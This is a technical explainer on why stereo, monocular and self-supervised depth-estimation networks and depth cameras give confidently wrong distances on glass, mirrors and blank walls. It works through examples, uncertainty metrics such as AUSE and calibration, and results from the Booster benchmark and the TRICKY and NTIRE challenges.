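# Confidently wrong depth estimates on glass, mirrors and textureless surfaces

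## How cameras and networks measure distance, and what counts as a confident error

Depth estimation is the branch of computer vision that recovers distance from images. It produces a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds the distance from the camera to whatever appears there. Robots use depth maps to steer around obstacles and grasp objects, and they often get them from cameras because cameras cost much less than laser scanners. Neural networks now produce the best depth maps, and they do well on ordinary scenes. *Booster* (Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues, 2023) puts the error rates of the best two-camera networks close to 1% on popular benchmarks.

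On glass, mirrors and blank walls, however, these networks often return smooth geometry that is false. *When Depth Lies* (2026) observes that a depth map can look plausible locally and still fail to represent the physical surfaces. Many networks therefore also output an uncertainty estimate for each pixel, which should be large wherever the depth is likely to be wrong. A robot can act safely on a faulty depth map if the uncertainty is high where the depth is wrong, but it is at risk if the uncertainty there is low.

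### Three kinds of network

A monocular network estimates depth from a single image. Geometry alone cannot determine distance from one image, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. The network therefore relies on what it learned in training about how scenes usually look, such as the relative sizes of objects and the layout of rooms. It may get the shape of a scene right but the scale wrong. In *Challenges of Depth Estimation for Transparent Objects*, Weibel, Sebeto and colleagues ran a monocular network called LeRes on glass and plastic objects and found that its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for only 17.3% of pixels. After they multiplied each depth map by a single corrective factor, the share rose to 61.5%. Researchers often rescale monocular depth this way before scoring it, but a robot without a reference distance cannot.

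A stereo network uses two cameras a known distance apart and measures depth by finding the same point in both images. Suppose the two cameras point the same way and the right one sits a distance B (the baseline) to the right of the left one. A point at sideways position X and depth Z falls at column fX/Z in the left image, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels, and at column f(X − B)/Z in the right. The difference between the two columns is the disparity d = fB/Z, and so

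Z = fB/d.

Near points have larger disparities than distant ones. The formula that converts disparity to distance is exact, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the network has matched the right pixels.

Self-supervised networks learn without depth labels. During training, the network estimates depth for one view of a scene, and the training program uses that depth and the camera's motion to predict a second view. The photometric error is the difference in brightness or colour between the predicted view and the real one, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Once trained, such a network usually works from a single image, so it is also monocular. If the training images come from one moving camera, the program must usually learn the motion along with the depth, and it recovers both only up to an unknown scale (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020, *On the uncertainty of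 self-supervised monocular depth estimation*). The method also assumes that surfaces keep the same brightness from one view to the next and that no surface has a uniform texture (Marsal, Chabot and colleagues, 2023, *MonoProb*).

### A glass door, a mirror and a blank wall

A robot stands 1.5 m from a closed glass door, and a patterned wall behind the door is 4.5 m from the robot. The robot's stereo cameras have a focal length f of 700 px and a baseline B of 0.12 m, so fB = 84 px·m. A point on the door should have a disparity of 84/1.5 = 56 px, and a point on the wall should have a disparity of 84/4.5, or about 18.7 px.

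Most methods of measuring depth with light assume that surfaces are Lambertian. *Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) defines a Lambertian surface as one that reflects light evenly in all directions and looks equally bright from every angle. Matte paint is close to Lambertian, but glass is not, because it has almost no colour or texture of its own and most of the light passes through it. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) simulated window panes with a reflectance of between 5.4% and 13.8% for light that arrives straight on. Nearly all the light that reaches the robot's cameras through the door therefore comes from the wall. A flat pane shifts the wall's apparent position by only a few millimetres, too little to matter here. The stereo network matches the wall's pattern in the two images, finds a disparity of 18.7 px and returns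 a depth of 4.5 m.

This is a very large error for stereo. A one-pixel matching error changes the depth by less than 3 cm at 1.5 m and by about 24 cm at 4.5 m. Here the disparity is off by more than 37 px, even though the network correctly matched two images of the same point on the wall and the geometry is right for that point.

A flat mirror in place of the door, also at 1.5 m, produces a virtual image, a reflected scene that appears to lie behind the glass. An object 1.5 m behind the robot is 3 m in front of the mirror, so it appears 3 m behind the mirror, at a depth of 4.5 m. Its disparity is again 18.7 px. Both cameras receive light consistent with a real object at that spot, and so would a third camera or a moving one, as long as the object's reflection stays within the mirror's edges. More views alone therefore do not expose the error. Detecting the mirror requires other evidence,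 such as its frame or the robot's own reflection.

A blank wall is hard to measure because the images contain hardly any evidence of its depth, whereas with the glass door and the mirror they contain good evidence for a wrong depth. Every patch of a textureless surface resembles its neighbours, so many disparities match about equally well. The network still has to return a value, so it infers one from the surroundings or from its training, and the result may be too near, too far or correct.

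The wall behind the glass door really is 4.5 m away, so whether 4.5 m is a wrong answer depends on what the depth is for. Karim and colleagues define the first physical surface as the nearest surface along a camera ray that would stop a physical probe. This is the pane, the mirror glass or, for a picture on a screen, the display panel. It is the surface that matters to a robot about to drive forward, which is why Zama Ramirez and colleagues label only the closest surface in their benchmark. Ameen and Baskaran note in *Beyond RGB-D* that navigation may give priority to the nearest transparent obstacle, while manipulation may require knowledge of what lies behind it. If a moving robot's map accepts 4.5 m, it marks everything up to the wall as empty, including the door. Space that is marked as empty although it contains a surface is called false free space. At half a metre per second, the robot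 would reach the glass in three seconds, although the map shows a clear path for nine.

A single image may not contain enough information to avoid these errors. Karim and colleagues stress that an open doorway, a mirror, a screen and a window can all produce the same picture. When they do, the image gives a monocular network no way to distinguish them. Real scenes usually offer some clue, such as a handle or a smudge, that a network could learn to use. Zama Ramirez and colleagues think monocular networks could in principle estimate meaningful depths for such surfaces, and they blame the remaining large errors on the lack of accurate labels in real training data. Accurate labels are lacking because the instruments that produce them fail on the same materials.

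### Why depth cameras fail on the same surfaces

A depth camera emits light, usually infrared. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) divides these cameras into two classes. Structured-light cameras project a known pattern and compute depth from where it lands. Time-of-flight cameras measure how long the emitted light takes to return, or how far its phase has shifted. Active stereo, which is closely related to structured light, uses two cameras and a projector that only adds texture. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) explains that the pattern need not be known in advance, as long as it is dense and does not repeat along the direction of matching.

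These methods help with blank walls, because a projector adds texture and a time-of-flight camera does not need it. They do not solve the problem of glass or mirrors, because the camera's own light also passes through glass and reflects off mirrors. A pulse that bounced off the glass door would return after 10 nanoseconds, but most of the pulse goes through to the wall and returns after 30. At the mirror, the pulse travels to the glass, on to the object and back by the same route, which also takes 30 nanoseconds.

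Two sorts of failure result. Sajjan, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *ClearGrasp*, distinguish missing depth, which often comes from bright highlights on the surface, from background depth, where light passes through the object and the camera reports whatever is behind it. (They call these Type I and Type II, and Jiang and colleagues use the same labels the other way round.) Which one occurs depends partly on the device:

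- On transparent objects, according to Weibel and colleagues, structured-light cameras tend to return no depth at all. Active stereo recovers a few points along the edges. In the worst case a sensor returns the surface behind the object, which could lead a robot into an unsafe movement.
- On shiny floors, *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) compared a structured-light Kinect, which left large holes, with a RealSense stereo camera, which mismatched pixels and returned entirely wrong depths.
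- Glass can become invisible to time-of-flight cameras, as Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Accurate Geometry Data for Dense 3D Vision Tasks*, show, and these cameras measure reflective and translucent materials as too far away.

Software can recognise a hole in a depth map because the pixels there have no value, so a cautious planner can treat the region as unknown. But if the camera records the depth of the background behind the glass, that value looks like any other measurement. Sajjan and colleagues found such values hard to detect, and warn that programs which fill in incomplete depth maps will spread them.

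Networks also learn these errors, because many training sets take their labels from depth cameras. Many tests use the same cameras as the reference. Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?*, measured the effect by building accurate 3D models of indoor scenes and training the same monocular network on labels from different sources. On transparent objects, the network's root-mean-square error was about 45 mm when trained with accurate labels and about 208 mm when trained on time-of-flight depth. When the second network was scored against the time-of-flight camera that had supplied its labels, its error was only 56 mm, because the reference contained the same mistakes the network had learned.

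### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training would not remove it. A network usually learns to predict it as a variance alongside the depth. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself. Researchers usually estimate it from the disagreement among several networks, or among several runs of one network with parts randomly switched off. Poggi and colleagues test both kinds of estimate and combinations of the two.

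The variance a network predicts for itself and the disagreement within an ensemble may both be low at the glass door. If the training labels came from a camera that mostly measured through windows, the network has seen many panes where the background depth counted as right, and its training gives no basis for predicting a large error at this one. An ensemble trained on those labels may agree on 4.5 m for the same reason. Disagreement is a sign of gaps in what the networks have learned, but networks that share a mistake need not disagree. This would have to be tested on real networks.

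A confident error is a wrong depth with low estimated uncertainty, so a robot would trust it. The definition needs one threshold for "wrong" and another for "low", and the number of confident errors depends on both. A hole in a depth map is a measurement failure but not a confident error, because it gives the robot no depth to act on. A wrong depth with suitably high uncertainty is not a confident error either.

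### Scoring the depth and the uncertainty

Two measures of accuracy are common in the field. Absolute relative error is the size of the error divided by the true depth, averaged over pixels. Delta-1 is the share of pixels for which the larger of estimate/truth and truth/estimate is below 1.25. At the glass door, the relative error is 3/1.5 = 2.0 and the larger ratio is 3, so the estimate clearly fails on both measures.

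Averages over the whole image can hide such a failure. If the pane fills 5% of an image and the depth is perfect everywhere else, the image scores 0.10 on absolute relative error and 95% on delta-1. For comparison, Poggi and colleagues report 0.090 and 91.4% on street scenes for Monodepth2, a widely used self-supervised network. A depth map that leads a robot into the door can therefore have respectable scores. For glass and mirrors, the useful scores are those calculated on the affected pixels alone.

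Five invented pixels from the robot's view show how the tests of uncertainty work. True depth here means depth to the first physical surface.

| Pixel | True depth (m) | Estimate (m) | Relative error | Ratio | Uncertainty (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Door frame | 1.50 | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Poster | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Blank side wall | 2.50 | 3.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
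| Glass pane | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.10 |

The mean relative error is 0.512, and three of the five pixels pass delta-1. Suppose the robot accepts any depth with an uncertainty below 0.2 m. It rejects the blank wall, whose depth is wrong, but it also rejects the door frame, whose depth is fine, and so loses a little useful information. The pane is a confident error because its depth is wrong and the robot accepts it.

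AUSE, the area under the sparsification error, tests whether the uncertainty puts pixels in the right order. In the procedure that Poggi and colleagues use, a program removes the most uncertain pixels step by step (2% of the image at a time) and recomputes the error of the rest after each step. It then repeats the exercise with an ideal ordering, which removes the pixels with the largest true error first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, and lower is better. With five pixels, each step removes one:

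| Pixels kept | Pixel just removed, by uncertainty | Mean error of the rest | Mean error under the ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (100%) | none | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 4 (80%) | blank side wall | 0.540 | 0.140 |
| 3 (60%) | door frame | 0.707 | 0.053 |
| 2 (40%) | poster | 1.010 | 0.030 |
| 1 (20%) | glass pane | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The gaps between the last two columns are 0, 0.400, 0.653, 0.980 and 0. Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 × (0.400 + 0.653 + 0.980), or about 0.41. Removing pixels at random would leave the error at 0.512 on average. Removing them in the order given by this uncertainty estimate increases the error for three steps, because it discards accurate pixels and keeps the pane. If the pane's uncertainty is raised from 0.10 m to 2 m and nothing else changes, AUSE drops to 0.006.

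A risk-coverage curve presents much the same information from the user's perspective. Coverage is the share of pixels (or of whole scenes) for which the system gives an answer, and risk is the error among those answers. The system abstains on the rest, meaning that it declines to answer because its evidence is insufficient. The third column of the table, read from the bottom up, is a risk-coverage curve. Risk is 0.020 at 20% coverage and jumps to 1.010 at 40%, where the pane is first included. If risk is instead defined as the share of answers that fail delta-1, it is zero at 20% coverage and one half at 40%. A designer can use the curve to look up how much coverage the system must give up to keep risk below a given level.

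Both tests depend only on the order of the pixels, which limits what a good score means. Marsal and colleagues point out that AUSE stays the same under any rescaling of the uncertainties that preserves their order. Multiplying every uncertainty in the first table by ten, or dividing it by a hundred, would leave AUSE unchanged but would change the robot's behaviour, because its threshold is fixed at 0.2 m. Suppose the pane has an uncertainty of 0.05 m and every other pixel in the image has 0.01 m. The pane is correctly ranked as most uncertain, but the robot still drives into it because 0.05 m is below the threshold. AUSE compares pixels within one image, whereas a robot applies the same threshold to every image.

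The threshold requires calibration, meaning that 0.1 m of uncertainty corresponds to about 0.1 m of error in any image. Marsal and colleagues propose measures of calibration that compare the uncertainty directly with the size of the error. One, absolute relative uncertainty (ARU), takes the difference between the two at each pixel, divides it by the true depth and averages the result. For the five pixels with the pane's uncertainty raised to 2 m, ARU is about 0.21. Multiplying all the uncertainties by ten raises ARU to 3.3 but leaves AUSE at 0.006.

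Real networks can also score alike on one test and differently on the other. Marsal and colleagues compared the basic version of their method with an earlier method by Poggi and colleagues, both trained on single-camera driving video. The two scored almost the same on AUSE for relative error, at 0.031 and 0.030, but the newer method was better on ARU, at 0.064 against 0.074. Some later work, including *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), reports a calibration error alongside AUSE. A study that reports only AUSE shows how well the uncertainty sorts the pixels of an image, but not whether a fixed threshold would have stopped the robot.

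## Glass and mirrors in the Booster benchmark

Depth cameras fail on glass, so a test of networks on glass needs another source of true depth. For the Booster benchmark, Zama Ramirez and colleagues arranged 85 indoor scenes with many transparent and shiny objects and photographed each one under several kinds of lighting, using two 12-megapixel cameras about 8 cm apart. To get the true depth, they then covered every transparent or shiny surface with paint or spray. Six portable projectors projected random coloured patterns onto the scene from different directions, and the cameras took up to 100 more pairs of images as the patterns changed.

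A stereo network called RAFT-Stereo measured the painted scenes. It describes each pixel by a list of features. For pixel j in row i of the left image and pixel k in the same row of the right image, it computes a similarity score

C_ijk = Σ_h f_ijh · g_ikh,

where f and g are the features of the two pixels and h runs over the list. Under a single pattern, a wrong pixel may score highly by chance, but only the right one is likely to score well under all of them. The team therefore averaged the scores over all the patterns before RAFT-Stereo chose its matches. The network then produced one disparity map for each pair, and the mean of these maps became the label. A second network sharpened it to full resolution. The variance between the maps served as an uncertainty estimate, which helped the team find the remaining errors and remove them by hand.

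Differences between the hundred pairs' depth estimates reveal errors here only because of the paint. If a glass door were left bare, most of the pattern would land on the wall behind it, and the hundred pairs would all give the wall's depth.

The labels look accurate. On 153 flat regions, they deviated from a fitted plane by 0.053 px on average. The team also scanned some scenes with a laser depth camera, and about 82% of its measurements came within 1 cm of the labels. The team used RAFT-Stereo to produce the labels and also tested it against them, which could have given it an advantage, but another stereo network, CREStereo, scored better.

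### Errors by material

The team labelled materials by hand, using four classes. Class 0 covers opaque, matt surfaces. Class 1 covers surfaces such as rough metal, glossy tiles and frosted glass, where reflected or transmitted objects are unrecognisable. Class 2 covers coloured glass and uneven mirrors, where those objects look distorted but recognisable. Class 3 covers clear glass and good mirrors, where they look almost real. The scale thus ranks surfaces by how real the reflected or transmitted objects look. The team considers this realism one of the main reasons that networks fail on such surfaces.

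The results for CREStereo follow this scale. In the table, bad-2 is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 2 px at full resolution. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing network, here on Booster's 228 training images and some images from Middlebury 2014, an older benchmark.

| Material class | Bad-2 before fine-tuning | Mean error before | Bad-2 after | Mean error after |
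|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opaque) | 25.55% | 2.12 px | 24.38% | 3.09 px |
| 1 | 36.31% | 5.62 px | 30.19% | 3.30 px |
| 2 | 62.77% | 20.89 px | 53.00% | 4.79 px |
| 3 (clear glass, mirrors) | 79.50% | 53.34 px | 67.40% | 18.93 px |

The high error rate on opaque surfaces comes largely from the size of the images, which CREStereo processed at a quarter of their resolution. When scored at that resolution, it got only 3.49% of class 0 pixels wrong, but still 56.25% of class 3 pixels. Excluding places that only one camera can see lowered the error rate over all materials only from 33.07% to 30.50%, so most of the errors occur elsewhere.

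On class 3, fine-tuning cut the mean error by almost two thirds but the share of wrong pixels by only 12 percentage points. Many estimates evidently moved towards the true surface without coming within 2 px of it. This still helps a robot considerably, since an error of 5 px is much less dangerous than one of 50 px. Clear glass has almost no features to match, so the retrained network presumably relies more on what surrounds the glass, such as frames and edges. Fine-tuning also slightly increased the mean error on opaque surfaces.

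The team fine-tuned two monocular networks, DPT and MiDaS, which gained less. On class 3, DPT's absolute relative error fell from 0.100 to 0.082, but MiDaS's rose from 0.094 to 0.099. The team believes monocular networks need much more labelled data because they work from context. It suspects DPT benefited because it processes the whole image at once, whereas MiDaS works more locally.

### Glass compared with mirrors

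Class 3 contains both mirrors and fully transparent surfaces, which cause different kinds of errors in networks' depth estimates. The team therefore outlined the two materials in the test images and scored them separately.

| Network and score | Glass, before fine-tuning | Mirrors, before | Glass, after | Mirrors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREStereo, bad-2 | 83.70% | 81.26% | 69.27% | 68.19% |
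| CREStereo, root-mean-square error | 49.94 px | 152.81 px | 22.36 px | 42.43 px |
| DPT, delta-1 | 87.47% | 99.69% | 91.12% | 99.94% |
| DPT, mean error | 98 mm | 65 mm | 81 mm | 60 mm |

CREStereo got about the same share of pixels wrong on glass and mirrors, but its errors on mirrors were three times as large. DPT did better on mirrors than on glass.

The team thinks that on glass, as in the running example, the stereo network very likely matches the background and returns too small a disparity. It explains the mirror errors differently. A stereo network searches for a left-image pixel's match only further to the left in the right image, because a real object cannot appear anywhere else. The team argues that reflections break this rule, so the network finds no proper match and produces large artefacts.

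The geometry of a flat mirror does not support this. Both cameras see the virtual image at the same fixed point behind the glass, so its disparity is positive (18.7 px in the running example). The match therefore lies to the left, where the network searches.

The team's reason could still apply to some pixels. A concave mirror, such as a shaving mirror, can direct light towards a focus behind the cameras, so the match lies to the right. At one edge of a flat mirror, the left camera sees a strip of the reflection that the frame hides from the right camera, so that strip has no correct match.

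But the larger errors may have a simpler cause. The false scene in a mirror is often further away than the background behind glass. If a glass panel stands 1.5 m from the robot, with a wall half a metre behind it, a match on the wall gives 84/2 = 42 px instead of the panel's 56 px, an error of 14 px. If a mirror replaces the panel and reflects a wall 3 m behind the robot, that wall appears at a depth of 6 m. Its disparity is 14 px, so the error is 42 px, three times as large, even though the network has matched both scenes perfectly.

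The two explanations predict different errors. A match on a flat mirror's virtual image has a disparity between zero and the mirror's own, so the error cannot exceed the mirror's disparity. Larger errors would have to be artefacts of the kind the team describes. Counting these larger errors would show how much each cause contributes, which a root-mean-square error cannot do.

The way monocular networks work plausibly explains DPT's results. The team points out that the background shows through clear glass as if nothing were in front of it, whereas a reflection in a mirror usually clashes with the wall around it, and a network that works from context can detect the clash. DPT does have an advantage, but the figures overstate it because the team adjusted each of its depth maps to fit the true depth before scoring. The stereo and monocular tests also used different scenes, so the table does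 not compare the two networks on the same mirrors.

### Labels from painted-over images

Painting real objects is slow, which limits how much training data it can supply. In 2023 some of the same researchers proposed doing the painting in software. Their method, described in *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* (Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues), starts with a photograph and a mask that marks the glass or mirror. A program fills the masked region with a uniform colour so that it looks opaque, and an existing monocular network estimates the depth of the altered image. Some objects vanished from the depth map with a single colour, such as grey, so the program repeats the process with five random colours and takes the median depth at each pixel. These medians serve as labels for fine-tuning a network on the original photographs.

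Fine-tuning on these labels raised DPT's score for the glass and mirrors in Booster by about 17% on the strictest accuracy measure, the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth. The same score fell by less than half a percentage point on NYU-V2, a standard set of indoor images with few such surfaces. Fine-tuning on the labels also improved stereo networks.

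The labels depend on the masks and on the network that fills in the depth. When the researchers used segmentation networks trained on other data to mask Booster images, some masks were badly wrong and the resulting depth maps bore no relation to the scene. They concluded that painting over glass is unsuitable at test time, when a robot would have no hand-drawn mask. Even with a perfect mask, the label is a network's estimate of the depth of an opaque object of the same shape, not a measurement.

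Zhang (2024) used the location of the glass during training to penalize wrong depth gradients inside non-Lambertian regions. Compared with a Depth Anything network, a widely used monocular model, accuracy on those surfaces rose by 33.39% on Booster and by 5.21% on the mirror dataset Mirror3D.

### The TRICKY and NTIRE challenges

Booster also became the basis of a series of competitions. In the 2024 contest at the TRICKY workshop, which was only for monocular networks, all six teams beat the baseline, ZoeDepth. Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues (2025) report in *TRICKY 2024 Challenge on Monocular Depth from Images of Specular and Transparent* that the entry that did best on glass and mirrors put 90.75% of those pixels within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth, against 48.03% for ZoeDepth. That entry was a version of Depth Anything V2 with extra training on Booster and synthetic scenes.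 The best entry over all materials, 3DCreators, used no extra training. It located the glass and mirrors with several segmentation networks and painted over most of them at test time, a step Costanzino and colleagues had advised against. It removed large mirrors and windows and filled the gaps with another network.

The 2025 contest at the NTIRE workshop had a stereo track and a monocular track. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images of Specular and Transparent*, scored glass and mirrors as one group and all other materials as another, instead of using classes 0 to 3. These are the stereo results:

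| Entry | Bad-2, glass and mirrors | Bad-8, glass and mirrors | Mean error, glass and mirrors | Bad-2, other materials | Bad-2, all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.47% | 14.21% | 4.66 px | 22.54% | 25.50% |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.20% | 16.37% | 5.14 px | 28.75% | 30.02% |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.25% | 16.28% | 5.79 px | 18.75% | 22.64% |
| weouibaguette | 52.30% | 23.63% | 18.54 px | 13.64% | 19.27% |
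| CREStereo (baseline) | 59.64% | 35.41% | 24.69 px | unclear | 35.75% |

The entry with the best score over all pixels, weouibaguette, had the worst score of the four on glass and mirrors, where its mean error was four times that of SRC-B. A robot designer who chose by overall score would have picked the entry most likely to miss a glass door. The baseline's published bad-2 of 8.34% on other materials must be a misprint, because its bad-4 is 13.93% and every pixel that is wrong by more than 4 px is also wrong by more than 2 px. The organisers' remark that the baseline did best on these materials is therefore doubtful.

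In the monocular track, the figures are the shares of pixels within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth:

| Entry | Glass and mirrors | Other materials | All pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavreniuk | 87.67% | 82.13% | 84.19% |
| colab | 86.64% | 80.22% | 82.93% |
| PreRdw | 84.58% | 79.10% | 80.47% |
| IPCV | 62.66% | 62.70% | 65.61% |
| ZoeDepth (baseline) | 45.21% | 60.23% | 61.31% |

The three leading entries were more accurate on glass and mirrors than on everything else, a large change from the networks in the original Booster tests. However, entrants could train on Booster's own training scenes, so the scores may not carry over to other buildings. The scores also leave out errors in overall scale, because the organisers replaced each estimate d̂ with αd̂ + β, choosing α and β for each image to fit the true depth as closely as possible. The error at the glass door still shows after this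 adjustment, because if a network gives the pane and the wall behind it the same value, they still have the same value afterwards. The organisers also noted that entries still did poorly on mirrors and water in some of the example images.

NTIRE held another round of its "Challenge on High-Resolution Depth of non-Lambertian Surfaces" in 2026, so the 2025 figures are not the latest. *NTIRE 2026 The Second Challenge on Day and Night Raindrop Removal* (2026) cites the report on that round.

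### Stereo confidence

The Booster tests and the 2024 and 2025 contests show how often networks are wrong on glass, but they didn't score uncertainty, so the results don't show whether a robot would have had any warning. Researchers have spent many years on methods that estimate the confidence of a stereo match, and the running example shows how some of them would behave.

For each pixel, a conventional stereo algorithm computes a matching cost at every candidate disparity and picks the disparity with the lowest cost. The shape of the resulting cost curve indicates how clear the choice was. The peak ratio divides the cost at the second-lowest local minimum by the cost at the lowest. A high ratio means one candidate fits clearly better than the others, while a ratio near 1 means two fit almost equally well, as can happen on a blank wall. Other measures use only the disparity map, such as the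 variance of the disparities around a pixel, on the assumption that disparities in a ragged region are probably wrong.

Left-right consistency compares two searches. The algorithm matches a left pixel p to a right pixel p′ and then searches in the opposite direction, from p′ back to the left image. The confidence is

−|d_L(p) − d_R(p′)|,

where d_L and d_R are the disparities from the two searches. It is zero, the highest possible value, if the second search returns to the starting pixel. Learned measures instead train a classifier or a neural network to predict which matches are correct, using the costs, the disparity map, the image or a combination of them.

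*On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares dozens of these measures on five datasets. It scores each measure by the area under its risk-coverage curve (AUC), where risk is the share of wrong disparities, so lower is better. If ε is the share of wrong pixels in an image, ranking the pixels at random gives an AUC of ε, and ranking them perfectly gives ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The table shows AUC, multiplied by 100, for Census-SGM, a common algorithm, on street scenes (KITTI 2012) and indoor scenes (Middlebury 2014). The learned measure, LAF, was trained on 20 pairs of KITTI images.

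| Measure | KITTI 2012 | Middlebury 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.33 | 26.68 |
| Left-right consistency | 6.16 | 19.65 |
| Peak ratio | 2.81 | 11.15 |
| Variance of nearby disparities | 1.97 | 12.02 |
| LAF (learned) | 1.44 | 10.44 |
| Perfect order | 0.79 | 4.57 |

Left-right consistency did poorly with all four conventional algorithms, ranking between 31st and 38th among nearly 50 hand-designed measures. One likely reason is that all pixels that pass the check perfectly get the same score, so the measure cannot rank them. Learned measures usually did better than hand-designed ones on images like their training images, but the best hand-designed measures sometimes matched or beat them on unfamiliar scenes.

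At the glass door, these measures would mostly make the wrong depth look reliable. Suppose a pixel in column 400 of the left image shows the wall through the glass. Its match is in column 400 − 18.7 = 381.3 of the right image. The reverse search from there leads back to column 400 with the same disparity of 18.7 px, so the left-right difference is zero. The cost curve has a sharp minimum at 18.7 px because the wall has a distinctive pattern. If the cost is 0.05 there and 0.60 at the next local minimum, the peak ratio is 12. At the door's true disparity of 56 px, the cost would be high because the algorithm would be comparing two different parts of the wall. The variance is also close to zero, since the neighbouring pixels show the same flat wall. The same happens at the mirror, with the virtual image in place of the wall.

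The left-right check does fail at one edge of the door. A 0.9 m wide door that faces the robot, set in an opaque partition, spans 700 × 0.9/1.5 = 420 px of the left image. In a strip about 37 px wide (56 − 18.7) along the door's right-hand edge, the left camera sees parts of the wall that the partition hides from the right camera. These pixels have no correct match, so most should fail the check. The rest of the door, about 91% of it, has a wrong depth and full left-right confidence.

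A learned measure that uses the image could do better, because it could learn to assign low confidence to regions that look like glass. This isn't possible from the disparity map alone, where the glass looks like an ordinary flat wall. The network needs examples with correctly labelled glass, and these were rare. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Open Challenges in Deep Stereo* that most stereo benchmarks lacked such surfaces or left them unlabelled. KITTI 2015 was an exception, because its makers had replaced the cars with computer models that included some shiny and transparent parts. The 2021 comparison included KITTI 2015, but its scores covered whole images and did not separate the glass.

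Some newer stereo networks estimate their own uncertainty. *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024) describes SEDNet, which learns disparity and uncertainty together. Part of its training pushes the distribution of its estimated uncertainties to match that of its actual errors. This could help with glass, but only if the training labels recorded the pane rather than the wall behind it.

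A search found no test that scores stereo confidence separately on glass or mirror pixels. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on Booster, since its training scenes include both true disparities and material masks. A researcher could compute the AUC on class 3 pixels alone and count how many wrong depths there fall below a fixed uncertainty threshold.

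## Networks trained without depth labels

Self-supervised networks avoid the shortage of accurate depth labels for glass and mirrors, but in training, the depth of a mirror's virtual image can score better than the depth of its glass.

### The training loss

The standard reference is Monodepth2, which Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained on single-camera video, on stereo pairs and on both. Its loss remains in use, and *SAP-Depth* (2026) combines the same photometric and smoothness terms. With video, one training step works on three consecutive frames:

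1. The depth network takes the middle frame and estimates a depth D(p) for every pixel p.
2. A second network, the pose network, takes the middle frame and a neighbouring one and estimates the camera's motion T between them.
3. The program calculates where each pixel should appear in the neighbouring frame, p′ = proj(K T D(p) K⁻¹ p). Here K holds the camera's focal length and image centre. K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a ray, D(p) picks a point on the ray, T expresses that point in the second camera's coordinates, and K projects it into the second image.
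4. The program copies the colour at p′ back to p. Doing this for every pixel warps the neighbouring frame into a prediction Ĩ of the middle frame I.
5. It compares the two images by their photometric error, F = 0.85 × (1 − SSIM)/2 + 0.15 × |I − Ĩ|. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares small patches and equals 1 when they are identical.
6. It adds a smoothness term, |∂ₓd| e^(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂ᵧd| e^(−|∂ᵧI|), where d is the inverse depth divided by its average over the image. This penalizes changes in depth, but less so where the image itself has an edge. Its weight is only 0.001.

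Training adjusts both networks to reduce the total. Godard and colleagues changed the loss to use, for each pixel, whichever neighbouring frame gives the smaller error, because an object hidden in one frame is often visible in the other. They also added an automatic mask that drops any pixel that matches the neighbouring frame at least as well without warping. The mask deals with cars that travel at the same speed as the camera. These cars stay in the same place in the image, as an infinitely distant object would, and earlier networks produced "holes" of infinite depth there.

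### The virtual image as the best answer

Suppose the robot in the running example films the mirror from 1.5 m away and moves 0.12 m to the right between two frames. The two frames then have the same geometry as a pair of images from its stereo cameras. A pixel in column 400 of the first frame shows a point on the reflected object, whose virtual image is 4.5 m away.

If the network estimates 4.5 m, the program samples the second frame 18.7 px to the left, at column 381.3, where the same point on the object appears. If the network estimates the correct 1.5 m, the program samples 56 px to the left, at column 344, where a point on the object 24 cm from the first appears. Suppose the first comparison gives an SSIM of 0.98 and a brightness difference of 0.01, and the second gives 0.10 and 0.30. The photometric error is then 0.01 for the virtual image and 0.43 for the glass, so training penalizes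 the correct depth about 40 times as heavily as the wrong one.

The rest of the loss does little to change this. A reflected wall is as flat as the glass, so the smoothness term is equally low for both depths inside the mirror. The jump in depth at the mirror's frame adds little to the loss because the image has an edge there. Both neighbouring video frames match best at 4.5 m. The automatic mask keeps the pixel because warping clearly improves the match. The pose network cannot account for the reflection by changing the estimated camera motion, because the rest of the room would no longer match.

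For some purposes, 4.5 m is the right depth to predict. *EfficientDepth* (2025) describes a network for synthesizing new views of a scene, where correct reprojection requires the depth of the reflected objects rather than that of the reflecting surface. The photometric loss also tests view synthesis.

Unlike the rest of the virtual image, the robot's own reflection moves with the camera. When the camera moves sideways along the mirror, the reflection stays in the same place in the image, and the automatic mask should remove it. When the camera moves straight towards the mirror, the reflection grows at the same rate as a mark on the glass would, so the loss favours 1.5 m. Training video of a robot approaching mirrors head-on would therefore contain some evidence for the right surface, but only in the pixels that show the robot's reflection.

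### Holes in shiny floors

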